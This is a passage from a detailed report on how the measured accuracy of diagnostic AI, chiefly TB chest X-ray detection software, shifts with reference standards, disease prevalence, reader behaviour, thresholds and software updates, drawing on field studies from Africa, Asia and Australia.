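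The same product's measured accuracy can also change with the test used as the truth. At a threshold of 0.15, Lunit had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 66% against culture, but 53% and 98% against the radiologists. The radiologists labelled about 63% of the X-rays as TB, and the software left nearly half of those unflagged. Leaving them unflagged is often the right decision if a programme wants to find people who need treatment.

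The two comparisons also cover different people. Migrants usually gave sputum only if their X-ray looked suspicious or a clinician suspected TB, so verification bias probably explains part of the rise in all three AUCs, though less of the change in ranking. Newer versions have replaced all three products, and the versions tested in Khayelitsha did not differ significantly in accuracy. A buyer still needs to know which reference standard produced a ranking, because the ranking based on the radiologist's readings is the wrong guide for a programme that confirms cases with Xpert or culture.

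### Estimating accuracy without a perfect test

If no available test is good enough to serve as the truth, researchers can treat the truth as unknown and estimate it from several imperfect tests. This is a latent class model, "latent" because nobody observes who is really ill. It works as follows:

1. Give several tests to the same people and count how many show each pattern of results, such as positive on X-ray but negative on both sputum tests.
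2. Assume that the people belong to two hidden groups, ill and well, and that each test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity.
3. Guess the prevalence and the accuracy of every test, and calculate how many people should show each pattern.
4. Adjust the guesses until the calculated counts match the observed ones as closely as possible.

Three tests produce eight patterns of results. Once the total number of people is fixed, seven of the eight counts are independent. That is enough to estimate the seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each test, but it leaves no data to check the estimates. Four tests give 15 independent counts for nine unknowns if no tests share mistakes. But each of the six pairs of tests could share mistakes among ill people and among well people, which adds 12 unknowns and brings the total to 21. Researchers therefore have to decide in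 advance which pairs' shared mistakes to ignore, or supply outside information about likely values.

*Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening* applied such a model to Kenya's 2016 national survey. The survey had X-rays for about 62,000 people but sputum results for only about 9,000, of whom 298 tested positive. The model combined CAD4TB version 6 scores with clinical officers' X-ray readings, sputum results, age, sex, cough and previous TB. It estimated that sputum testing finds 97% of TB cases in people who have coughed for more than two weeks but only 70% in everyone else. CAD4TB's estimated sensitivity and specificity were 95% and 83% at a threshold of 55, and both were 90% at a threshold of 61.

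Those sensitivities are hard to reconcile with the raw scores. A quarter of the 298 people with positive sputum, about 75, scored below 58. The model estimates about 350 cases in total, so at a sensitivity of 90% with a threshold of 61, only about 35 of them should have scored below 61. Both figures can be right only if at least 40 of the positive sputum results were false.

The model implies that many of the positive sputum results were false. To help the model converge, the Kenyan team fixed the specificity of sputum testing at 99%. At that specificity, about 87 of the roughly 8,700 tested people without TB would test positive, nearly a third of all positive results. At 99.8%, about 17 would. If the true specificity was above 99%, CAD4TB missed more people with TB than the model estimates.

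### Assumptions the data cannot check

Estimates of TB prevalence can depend heavily on whether researchers assume that tests make independent mistakes. In *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, Keter, Lynen and colleagues (2023) used six indicators for 4,976 people from health camps in KwaZulu-Natal who had given sputum: symptoms, the radiologist's reading, two versions of CAD4TB, Xpert Ultra and culture. When they assumed that all six made independent mistakes, the model estimated that 18.6% had TB. When they allowed some tests to share mistakes, both in people with TB and in people without it, the estimate fell to 1.1%.

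Three of the six indicators read the same X-ray. An old scar can make all three positive, and a model that assumes independence treats their agreement as strong evidence of TB. Keter and colleagues rejected the 18.6% prevalence estimate because it was unrealistic for the region. This was sensible, but it means they relied on knowledge from outside the data to choose between the models.

A later analysis of the same camps, *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* (2024), also covers the people who never gave sputum. It estimates the accuracy of CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 18.28:

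| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Xpert Ultra and culture as the truth, count the untested as healthy | 89.9% | 64.7% |
| Latent class model, count the untested as healthy | 96.9% | 64.8% |
| Latent class model that estimates results for the untested, assuming the sputum tests work equally well in them | 88.6% | 64.8% |
| The same, but allowing the sputum tests to be less sensitive in the untested | 89.0% | 64.8% |

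As in Uganda, the method hardly affects specificity. Sensitivity varies by eight points, and the plausible range in the third row runs from 55% to 98%. A programme can use these results to predict how many Xpert tests it will need, but they are a weaker guide to how many cases it will miss. The 89.9% figure is also partly a result of the threshold, which the team chose to detect at least 90% of the cases that Xpert Ultra or culture had confirmed.

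The 2024 paper recommends the method in the bottom row, which estimates that Xpert Ultra finds 62% of cases and culture 66%. It reports a check of the method on 100 simulated populations in which the truth was known and the software's true sensitivity was 86.9%. Treating the sputum tests as the truth gave an estimate of 74.9%, mostly because of false positives like those in the first example above. The recommended method gave 82.9%. But the pairs of tests that shared mistakes in the simulation were the same pairs the method allowed for, so the results show only that the method works if its assumptions are right.

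The model allows for shared mistakes between the radiologist and CAD4TB in people with TB, and between Xpert Ultra and culture, but it makes the doubtful assumption that the X-ray readings are independent of the sputum tests. Keter and colleagues argued in 2023 that any overlap between their mistakes is probably small, since many people with confirmed TB and an abnormal X-ray have no symptoms, but that argument is more about symptoms than bacteria. The lower scores in smear-negative patients, and in the extra cases from Khayelitsha, suggest that the overlap is real. If so, the model overestimates the accuracy of both the sputum tests and CAD4TB.

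Statistical checks are unlikely to settle the question. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests, two of which tended to make the same mistakes on ill people, under 504 combinations of settings. They then fitted a model that assumed the tests were independent and used standard plots to look for the pair that broke the assumption. The plots identified the right pair about 12% of the time and the other two tests about 65% of the time. A likely reason is that the model treats agreement between the two dependent tests as the truth, so agreement between the other two looks like dependence. The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the dependent tests by about nine percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases.

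Newer methods help only in part. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that a more flexible model greatly reduces the error when researchers already know which tests share mistakes. They also tried including a link between every pair of tests and shrinking the weak links towards zero. This worked reasonably well when tests shared mistakes only among ill people or only among well people, but the calculation often failed to converge under more complicated patterns. TB screening seems to be one of the complicated cases, since the KwaZulu-Natal estimate became plausible only after the model allowed shared mistakes in both groups.

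### When the tool's inputs contain the clinician's suspicion

Incorporation bias may have inflated the PPV in Chhattisgarh. It is also a risk when the reference standard is a radiologist's reading, because the radiologist and the software look at the same image. Human judgement can also affect the information that the tool receives.

Software that predicts illness from hospital records can appear to detect an illness when it is partly detecting that somebody already suspects it, according to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). A nurse who is worried about a patient measures blood pressure more often, and a doctor may order a blood culture. The software can learn that these actions precede a diagnosis. The paper cites a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity,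 without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, came close to the published accuracy of models using full records.

This differs from data leakage, where software uses information from the future, such as a discharge code. The blood culture order is already in the record when the software runs, so a check for leakage will not flag it. The problem appears when a hospital wants a warning before anyone is worried, because no one has ordered the culture yet.

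Yang and colleagues give the example of an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was 0.62 when researchers counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they left out predictions made after the first sign that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a 2026 study, an updated version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the whole stay and 0.80 to 0.90 when researchers counted only predictions made before the first relevant order for antibiotics or tests.

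Neither drop measures exactly how much the software's accuracy depended on clinicians. As Yang and colleagues point out, cutting the record short also changes which patients remain and how many of them have the disease. Deleting the orders from the inputs does not solve the problem either, because a worried nurse takes extra measurements that stay in the record. Researchers therefore have to test the software on predictions made before the earliest recorded sign of suspicion, although a clinician may already have been worried without writing it down.

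Software that reads only a chest X-ray receives far fewer such clues than software that reads a whole hospital record. The risk grows if a developer adds symptoms, referral notes or earlier test orders to the score. A rural clinic with few staff and few tests, the kind of place where the software could help most, would have little of that information.

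## The share of screened people who are ill (prevalence)

Most of a tool's flags in the clinic can be wrong even if its validation study recruited the right patients, tested all of them and used a faultless reference standard, because the share of people who are ill is usually much smaller in a screening programme than in a validation study.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the chance that someone is ill before a test into the chance after it. Let *p* be the prevalence, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Of everyone screened, a share *p* × *Se* is ill and flagged, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*) is well and flagged. PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

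- PPV = *p* × *Se* ÷ [*p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)]

The rule is easier to use with odds. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 90% of ill people and 10% of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine. Where 20% of people are ill, the odds go from 1 to 4 before the test to 9 to 4 after it, which is a PPV of 69%. Where 1% are ill, they go from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, and PPV is 8%. The tool is the same in every row of this table:

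| Prevalence | Flagged, per 1,000 screened | Ill people among them | PPV | Confirmatory tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 260 | 180 | 69% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 140 | 45 | 32% | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 9 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5% | 104 | 4 or 5 | 4% | 23 |

As prevalence drops from 20% to 1%, false alarms rise only from 80 to 99 per 1,000 people screened. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, falls mainly because there are fewer ill people to find.

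At low prevalence, better specificity improves PPV far more than better sensitivity does. If 1% of people are ill, raising the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 100% lifts PPV only from 8% to 9%, while raising its specificity from 90% to 98% lifts it to 31%. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) compares two blood tests for latent TB infection, with sensitivities of 81% and 88%. The more sensitive test finds 14 extra infections per 1,000 people where 20% are infected, but fewer than one where 1% are.

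A 2025 contest for software that looks for early cancer in the gullet showed that tools can do badly on realistic test data. The patients had Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer and requires regular camera checks. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, scored the entries at a ratio of 100 normal images to one with early cancer or precancer. They calculated each entry's PPV at the threshold that caught 90% of the abnormal images. Eleven teams finished. Several ranked the images well, but PPV stayed low for most of them.

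One team's model had an AUC of 0.77 on the contest's development images and a PPV of 1.1%. Flagging every image would have given a PPV of 1.0%. To catch 90% of the abnormal images, the model had to flag about 79% of the normal ones.

Another team reported a PPV of 1.5% in the development phase and 16.3% on the full dataset, although its AUC was almost the same (0.83 and 0.82). The mix of images probably explains the difference in PPV. About one in eight of the contest's full set of test images was abnormal, before the organisers reduced the share to one in 100. By Bayes' rule, a PPV of 16.3% at one in eight corresponds to about 1.4% at one in 100, so the software need not have improved.

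### What a low PPV costs

Each flag uses scarce resources, such as specialist appointments, and finding one case takes an average of 1/PPV appointments. Suppose an eye specialist can see 20 flagged patients on each monthly visit to a district. With the tool in the table, about 14 of them will need treatment or monitoring if 20% of the people screened have serious eye disease, but only one or two will if 1% do.

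When tests are in short supply, false alarms also lead to missed cases. Suppose a team screens 2,000 villagers, 20 of whom have TB, and has 100 Xpert cartridges. The software flags 216 people, 18 of them ill. If the team tests flagged people in the order they arrived, it will run out of cartridges before reaching half of them and will find about eight cases. That is about 40% of the people with TB, even though the software's sensitivity is 90%. Testing the people with the highest scores first would miss fewer cases.

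A PPV of 8% can still be acceptable. It means about 12 confirmatory tests per TB case, and WHO's 5% target for TB referrals allows 20. Screening first also makes a positive confirmatory test more likely to be right. Suppose Xpert detects 70% of TB cases and gives a false positive in 1% of people without TB, so that a positive result multiplies the odds of TB by 70. Only 41% of positive results would be right if staff tested all the villagers, compared with 86% if they tested only flagged people, provided that the software and Xpert make their mistakes independently.

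### A retinal tool in Western Australia, 2016–2017

The best-known field example is a trial that ran from December 2016 to May 2017, before US regulators had approved any AI product for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A general practice with four doctors in Midland, Western Australia, tested a research system for detecting the condition. Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues (2018) report in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* that two nurses learned to use the camera in one to two weeks, and that 193 of the practice's 216 patients with diabetes agreed to take part. An ophthalmologist graded every patient's images, so the trial avoided the verification bias that affects TB programmes.

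The software flagged 17 patients. Two of them had disease serious enough to refer, and the ophthalmologist found no others. PPV was therefore 2 out of 17, or 12%.

The tool's specificity barely changed. It was 92% in Midland, compared with 93% in the team's earlier validation on stored images. At 93%, the practice should have expected about 13 false alarms, and it had 15. Prevalence differed far more, with disease in about a third of the stored images but 1% of the Midland patients. If a third of the Midland patients had been ill, the same error rates would have given a PPV of nearly 90%.

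The study had too few cases to show reliably how often the software misses disease, since finding two out of two is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 16%. The software misclassified drusen, yellowish deposits in the retina, as diabetic damage in six of the 15 false alarms, and reflections or uneven light caused others. Kanagasingam and colleagues suggest that an ophthalmologist should look at the flagged images before anyone refers the patient. In Midland, that would have meant reviewing images from fewer than one patient in ten, which would have taken far less of a specialist's time than 17 appointments.

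A later Australian study was done in endocrinology and Indigenous health clinics, where serious eye disease was much more common. In *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 32 of the 203 patients in the main analysis had disease that needed referral. Specificity was lower than in Midland, at 87.7%, but PPV was five times as high, at 59.6%. At Midland's prevalence, the later tool would have had a PPV of about 7%. A ranking of the two tools by PPV would therefore mostly reflect how common the disease was in each study's clinics.

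### Whether sensitivity and specificity stay the same

Textbooks usually explain that PPV changes with prevalence but sensitivity and specificity do not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a primer for doctors, calls sensitivity and specificity "inherently stable measures of test performance" for practical purposes, but notes that some features of studies and populations can make them vary.

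Sensitivity is calculated only from ill people, so adding more ill people of exactly the same kind cannot change it. But clinics with more disease usually differ from other clinics in other ways too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an analysis of 23 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. In about one in three, sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose, while sensitivity had no consistent trend. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in a meta-analysis, the change in either measure ranged from 0 to 40 points.

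A larger analysis of 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where prevalence was higher. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting an ill person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, and the odds of correctly clearing a person without the disease were 0.47 times those in the lowest quarter. At these ratios, a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity where the disease is rare would have about 85% sensitivity and 81% specificity where it is common.

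*Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a letter in reply, argues that this pattern is unsurprising and does not contradict the textbooks. The 6,909 results come from different tests for different diseases, and a test needs very high specificity to be useful where few people are ill. If doctors adopt only highly specific tests in such places, specificity and prevalence will be linked even though neither affects the other. This is a fair warning against reading the trend as cause and effect, but it does not account for the trend, because the analysis ranked studies by prevalence within each meta-analysis and so mostly compared studies of the same test.

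The size of the change in accuracy matters more to someone choosing a tool than the dispute about its causes. In studies where 25% of patients had a blood clot in the lung, CT scans had an estimated sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 97%. In studies where 82% had a clot, the estimates were 98% and 58%. A doctor whose patients have a 30% chance of a clot would calculate a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) of 89% from studies with a similar prevalence, but 73% from studies where 57% of patients had a clot.

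### Why they move

The loss of accuracy comes partly from the mix of mild and severe cases and partly from referral. Someone usually decides who gets tested, and that decision changes the makeup of both the ill and the healthy groups.

In a hypothetical village of 1,000 people, ten have TB, 90 have another lung disease and 900 have healthy lungs. A CAD program flags nine of the ten people with TB, half of those with other lung diseases and 5% of the healthy, so its specificity is 91%. If a nurse instead X-rays only people with a cough, the group includes seven of the ten with TB, 60 of the 90 with other lung diseases and 90 of the 900 with healthy lungs.

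| | Everyone | People the nurse selects |
|---|---|---|
| People X-rayed | 1,000 | 157 |
| Prevalence | 1% | 4.5% |
| Specificity | 91% | 77% |
| PPV | 9% | 15% |

If the nurse's supervisor put the new prevalence into Bayes' rule but kept the old specificity, the predicted PPV would be 32%, twice the true figure. Specificity had fallen because the filter removed most of the healthy people and kept most of the people with diseased lungs, who were harder to clear. In a simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, shifting the whole population towards illness changed sensitivity and specificity by about 30% each and the likelihood ratios tenfold.

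Errors in the reference test can also make a tool's measured accuracy vary with prevalence, even when the tool's real error rates are constant. If the reference test finds every case but wrongly identifies 1% of healthy people as ill, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90% will appear to have a sensitivity of 87% at 20% prevalence and only 50% at 1% prevalence.

### Readers who rarely see the disease

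Unlike software with a fixed threshold, people may judge an image differently after seeing many normal ones. Psychologists have found that people who search images for a target miss it more often when it is rare, which they call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when 1% did. Cancers are rarer still in North American breast screening programmes, which find three or four per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

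Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of prevalence on radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

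The radiologists knew that the session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues think motivation is unlikely to explain the results, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. They also say a cleaner experiment isn't feasible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

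The effect can also get into the data that developers use. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people who label images for AI training also miss more targets when targets are rare. Combining several people's answers usually reduced the errors, except where more than half of the individual answers were misses. For example, if five labellers each independently miss a target 60% of the time, their majority vote misses it 68% of the time.

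### Reader studies with too many cancers

Researchers often test whether AI helps doctors by running a reader study, in which clinicians judge the same images with and without the software. Because cancer is rare, they include extra cancer cases, often enough that a third or half of the images show disease. If this changes how the readers behave, the study's results for the software may also be misleading.

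*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used mammograms of 758 women screened in Stockholm between 2010 and 2013, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. The study compared the original screening decisions with those of three radiologists, who read the mammograms first without and later with Lunit's AI program, Insight MMG. The program's threshold came from an earlier study, which had set it so that the program's specificity matched that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening.

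| Who read the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists, routine screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists, half with cancer, no AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists, half with cancer, with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study radiologists would have recalled a third of healthy women, more than any screening programme could sustain. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and unconsciously became more willing to recall. The study radiologists also did not know about symptoms or earlier biopsies, as the original radiologists did, which may have contributed.

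In the reader study, the software appears to make doctors miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. With AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed. But these radiologists began with higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the software, and their results moved towards its own. Radiologists in routine screening start at 61% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If they were also drawn towards the software's 69% and 96%, they would find more cancers and recall slightly more healthy women. The study did not test this, but it means that an enriched reader study can get even the direction of the software's effect wrong.

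*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, published in 2026, acknowledges that enrichment may make readers more vigilant and warns against treating its rates as estimates for screening programmes. It uses a common defence of enriched studies, that comparisons between its own groups remain valid because every group had the same enrichment. This makes the comparisons valid for readers with that level of vigilance, but not necessarily for readers in a screening programme. The study also weights its results to a realistic prevalence, which corrects the PPV but cannot show how the readers would have behaved at that prevalence.

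### How large the prevalence effect is

Several studies have found that prevalence has little or no effect on readers' accuracy. Boone, Halligan and colleagues (2011), in *Systematic review*, went through 11,247 abstracts and found only three studies that had varied the prevalence. In one, which used only 24 cases, six readers looked for blood clots in images of lung arteries, and their sensitivity rose from 60% to 75% when the share with clots rose from 20% to 60%. The other two, by a single research group, used 14 readers and a set of 1,632 chest images, and found no significant change in accuracy between 2% and 28% prevalence. Neither tested the prevalence of 50% or more that many reader studies use, or the 0.3% of real screening.

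Boone and colleagues also include a mammography study in which 27 radiologists had higher sensitivity and specificity in routine practice than in a test set where a quarter of the women had cancer. This contradicts Evans and colleagues, who found a higher miss rate in the clinic. But the clinic and the test set contained different women, so the test set may have been harder.

Expecting a different prevalence may have little effect on its own. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, researchers showed 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, on two occasions and told most of the radiologists different numbers of abnormal images to expect. The AUC did not change significantly. This is weaker evidence against the prevalence effect than it looks, because the effect is mainly a change in how readily people report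 a finding, which can leave the AUC unchanged.

People who read medical images may also need to learn that a disease is rare before they adjust. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a 2025 experiment, both experts and novices changed how readily they reported immature blood cells in images as the share of such cells changed, but only if they received feedback on their answers. A screening radiologist gets that feedback slowly, and a health worker who refers patients to a distant hospital may never get it.

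On balance, the evidence supports an effect of prevalence on specialists who read screening images, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. The 18-point gap in missed cancers at the American hospital is the most realistic measurement, but some of that gap may come from the difference between a clinic and an experiment.

Even less is known about non-specialists, who read many of the images in low-resource clinics. In *Hip fracture or not?*, doctors with expertise in hip fractures became more reluctant to report one when fractures were rare, as the prevalence effect predicts, but paediatricians, dentists and other doctors without that expertise became more likely to. A team that pairs a CAD program with a nurse or a general doctor therefore cannot assume that its readers will err in the same direction as the radiologists in published studies.

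## Cut-off scores that do not carry over

A programme that buys a CAD product has to choose a threshold, and the quickest way is to copy one from the manufacturer or a published study. The copied threshold can work badly at the new site even if the software ranks X-rays as well there as anywhere else.

Manufacturers' advice on thresholds also differs. For the versions that Gelaw and colleagues ran on migrants' X-rays, Lunit offered three thresholds (0.15, 0.30 and 0.45), depending on whether the user was more concerned about missed cases or false alarms. The maker of qXR offered two (0.55 and 0.75). The maker of CAD4TB offered none and told users to work one out from their own data, although a recommended threshold of 60 out of 100 existed by version 7.

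### What a score of 0.5 means

A CAD score is not a probability of TB. It would be one only if the company had calibrated the software, for example by adjusting the scores until half of the people who scored 0.5 were ill. Of the people tested in Uganda who scored between 0.4 and 0.59, 2.5% had a positive Xpert result. Each company also chooses its own scale, so two equally accurate products can give the same X-ray very different scores.

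In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024) ran 12 commercial products on X-rays from South Africa's 2017–2019 national survey. The sample had 258 people with confirmed TB and 516 randomly chosen people whose sputum tests had not confirmed it. The table shows six of the products.

| Product | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
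|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus version 1 | 89.1% | 0.48 | 67.1% |
| JF CXR-2 version 2 | 86.0% | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| qXR version 3 | 80.6% | 0.18 | 62.3% |
| Lunit version 4.9 | 80.2% | 0.07 | 67.7% |
| ChestEye version 2.4 | Below 50% | 0.08 | 61.3% |
| XrayAME version 1 | Below 50% | 0.02 | 36.9% |

Nexus and Lunit were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.897 and 0.902, but one needed a threshold of 0.48 and the other 0.07. A buyer who compared all the products at 0.5 would reject ChestEye for missing more than half of the people with TB, although at 0.08 it did about as well as qXR at 0.18.

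RADIFY had the lowest specificity in the comparison, at 32.5%. That was measured at 82.6% sensitivity, the closest it came to 90%, and its specificity would have been even lower at 90% sensitivity. Everyone in the sample had symptoms or an X-ray that a survey doctor considered abnormal, so all of these specificities are probably lower than they would be among everyone screened.

### The same version in different places

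Published thresholds detected a smaller share of cases in the South African sample than in earlier studies, even with the same software version. An earlier study reported 90% sensitivity for CAD4TB version 7 at a threshold of 50, but Qin and colleagues found 64% at the same threshold. In another study, where 72% of participants were 55 or older, the published thresholds detected more than 95% of cases. In South Africa, those thresholds detected 83% of cases with qXR, 76% with InferRead and 66% with CAD4TB.

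Several studies have worked out the cut-off score at which CAD4TB version 7 reaches about 90% sensitivity. One of them, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2024), covers adults who came to health centres with a cough of at least two weeks.

| People X-rayed | Threshold for about 90% sensitivity (0–100) |
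|---|---|
| National survey, South Africa | 3 |
| National survey, Lesotho | 13 |
| Health camps, KwaZulu-Natal | 18 |
| Patients with a long cough, five countries | 29 |
| Earlier triage study | 50 |

The thresholds are higher for people who sought care, which fits the spectrum effect. That effect less easily explains the gap between South Africa and Lesotho, neighbouring countries that ran similar surveys.

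Part of the explanation may be that this kind of threshold depends on very few people. A threshold with 90% sensitivity is the score below which the lowest-scoring tenth of ill people fall, which was 26 people in the South African sample. If the sputum tests gave false positives for one in 200 healthy people, about 13 of those 26 would not have had TB, and the true sensitivity at a threshold of 3 would have been about 94%. The team could then have raised the threshold and still met its target.

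InferRead also needed different thresholds, 0.26 in the South African survey sample and 0.12 in Lusaka, according to *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025). The two studies may have used different versions of the software. At 0.12, specificity was 39% and the software flagged 65% of the 1,890 people in Lusaka, so it would have avoided only about a third of the sputum tests.

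### Thresholds chosen on a study's own data

Two studies of patients with a long cough had more encouraging results. In *A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison*, Worodria, Castro and colleagues (2026) compared seven products on the X-rays of 3,901 outpatients in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%. CAD4TB had the highest specificity, and qXR and Lunit also reached 70%, the minimum WHO had set for a triage test. Crowder and colleagues found a specificity of 70.3% for CAD4TB version 7, also at 90% sensitivity, in 1,392 patients from five of the same countries.

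The two studies are not independent confirmations. Many of the same researchers worked on both, and Crowder and colleagues chose CAD4TB from five products because an earlier analysis by Worodria's team had ranked it first.

Crowder and colleagues also chose the threshold, 28.61, after seeing the results, because it gave 90% sensitivity in their own patients. Almost any product reaches 90% sensitivity at some threshold, so the study's finding is the specificity at 28.61 rather than the 90%.

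A threshold that catches 90% of 303 TB cases could catch anywhere from about 86% to 93% of cases among new patients at the same clinics. The published range for specificity, 67.5% to 73.0%, leaves out this uncertainty because it treats the threshold of 28.61 as fixed in advance. In the South African sample, each extra point of sensitivity with CAD4TB lowered specificity by about 1.7 points. At that rate, the specificity at a true 90% sensitivity could be about six points above or below 70.3%. Exceeding the 70% target by 0.3 points is therefore weak evidence that the software meets it.

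Choosing a threshold on 303 cases makes the results, on average, only slightly better than they would be in new patients of the same kind. Using one threshold for different kinds of patients matters more. Vietnam and Uganda supplied 198 of the 303 cases and the Philippines supplied 29, so the threshold mostly suits patients in Vietnam and Uganda.

Crowder and colleagues' best combination of tests flagged anyone with a CAD4TB score of at least 49.68 or a positive result on a blood test of gene activity. Its sensitivity was 90% overall, 94% in men and 81% in women. It found all 23 people with TB in India but 18 of 29 (62%) in the Philippines. A clinic in the Philippines that relied on the overall figure would expect to miss one case in ten but might miss more than one in three, although 29 cases leave a wide margin of error.

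### After a software update

A threshold that suits a programme can stop working when the company updates the software. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* (Codlin, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 3.1.0.0 and 3.9.0.1 on the same 2,708 X-rays from community screening in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam. Of the people screened, 280 had a positive Xpert result. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 with the newer version.

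| Version | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1.0.0 | 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| 3.9.0.1 | 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A programme that kept its old threshold would have sent 570 more people for Xpert and found 17 more cases, or one for every 34 extra tests. The old version had needed about six tests per case. These 1,568 people were not typical of everyone screened, because on-site radiologists had chosen nearly all of them for testing based on their X-rays. The increase across a whole programme could therefore be proportionally larger or smaller.

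The new version was slightly better at ranking X-rays, with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 0.76. The improvement came almost entirely at thresholds that would miss at least a quarter of cases. When Codlin and colleagues reset the threshold to restore 90% sensitivity, the new version was no more specific than the old one. The AUC rose more among people who had had TB before, from 0.67 to 0.73, so some programmes may still benefit.

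Other updates have shifted scores the opposite way. Experts told the team in Manila that version 7 of CAD4TB would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, a comparison from South Africa and Lesotho, reports that version 7 was clearly more accurate and that the two versions needed different thresholds.

When scores rise and the threshold stays the same, staff notice because samples pile up at the laboratory within days. They don't notice when scores fall. The laboratory has less work and the share of positive tests probably goes up, so the programme looks more efficient while it misses more cases. Chen, Pan and colleagues recommend that programmes stay on one version, run any new version alongside it before switching, and keep a way to go back. Codlin and colleagues think few programmes will run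 two versions in parallel, and they criticise developers for giving little guidance on what each update changes.

### Setting the threshold by laboratory capacity

Programmes rarely have the hundreds of confirmed cases that a proper accuracy study needs. Carnimeo and colleagues describe a simpler method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Manila. From May to October 2022, before the team introduced CAD4TB version 7, radiologists on its X-ray truck referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for Xpert. The team then scored the same 641 X-rays with the software. The 224th highest score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would have led to the same number of referrals. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases.

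The laboratory could take about 30 samples a day from people the software flagged, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could flag at most about 35% of the people screened. In the first two weeks it flagged 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold to 28, which would have flagged 29 of the 88. A group of 88 is too small to reliably distinguish 37.5% from 35%, but over the next eight months the software flagged about 33%, which was within the limit.

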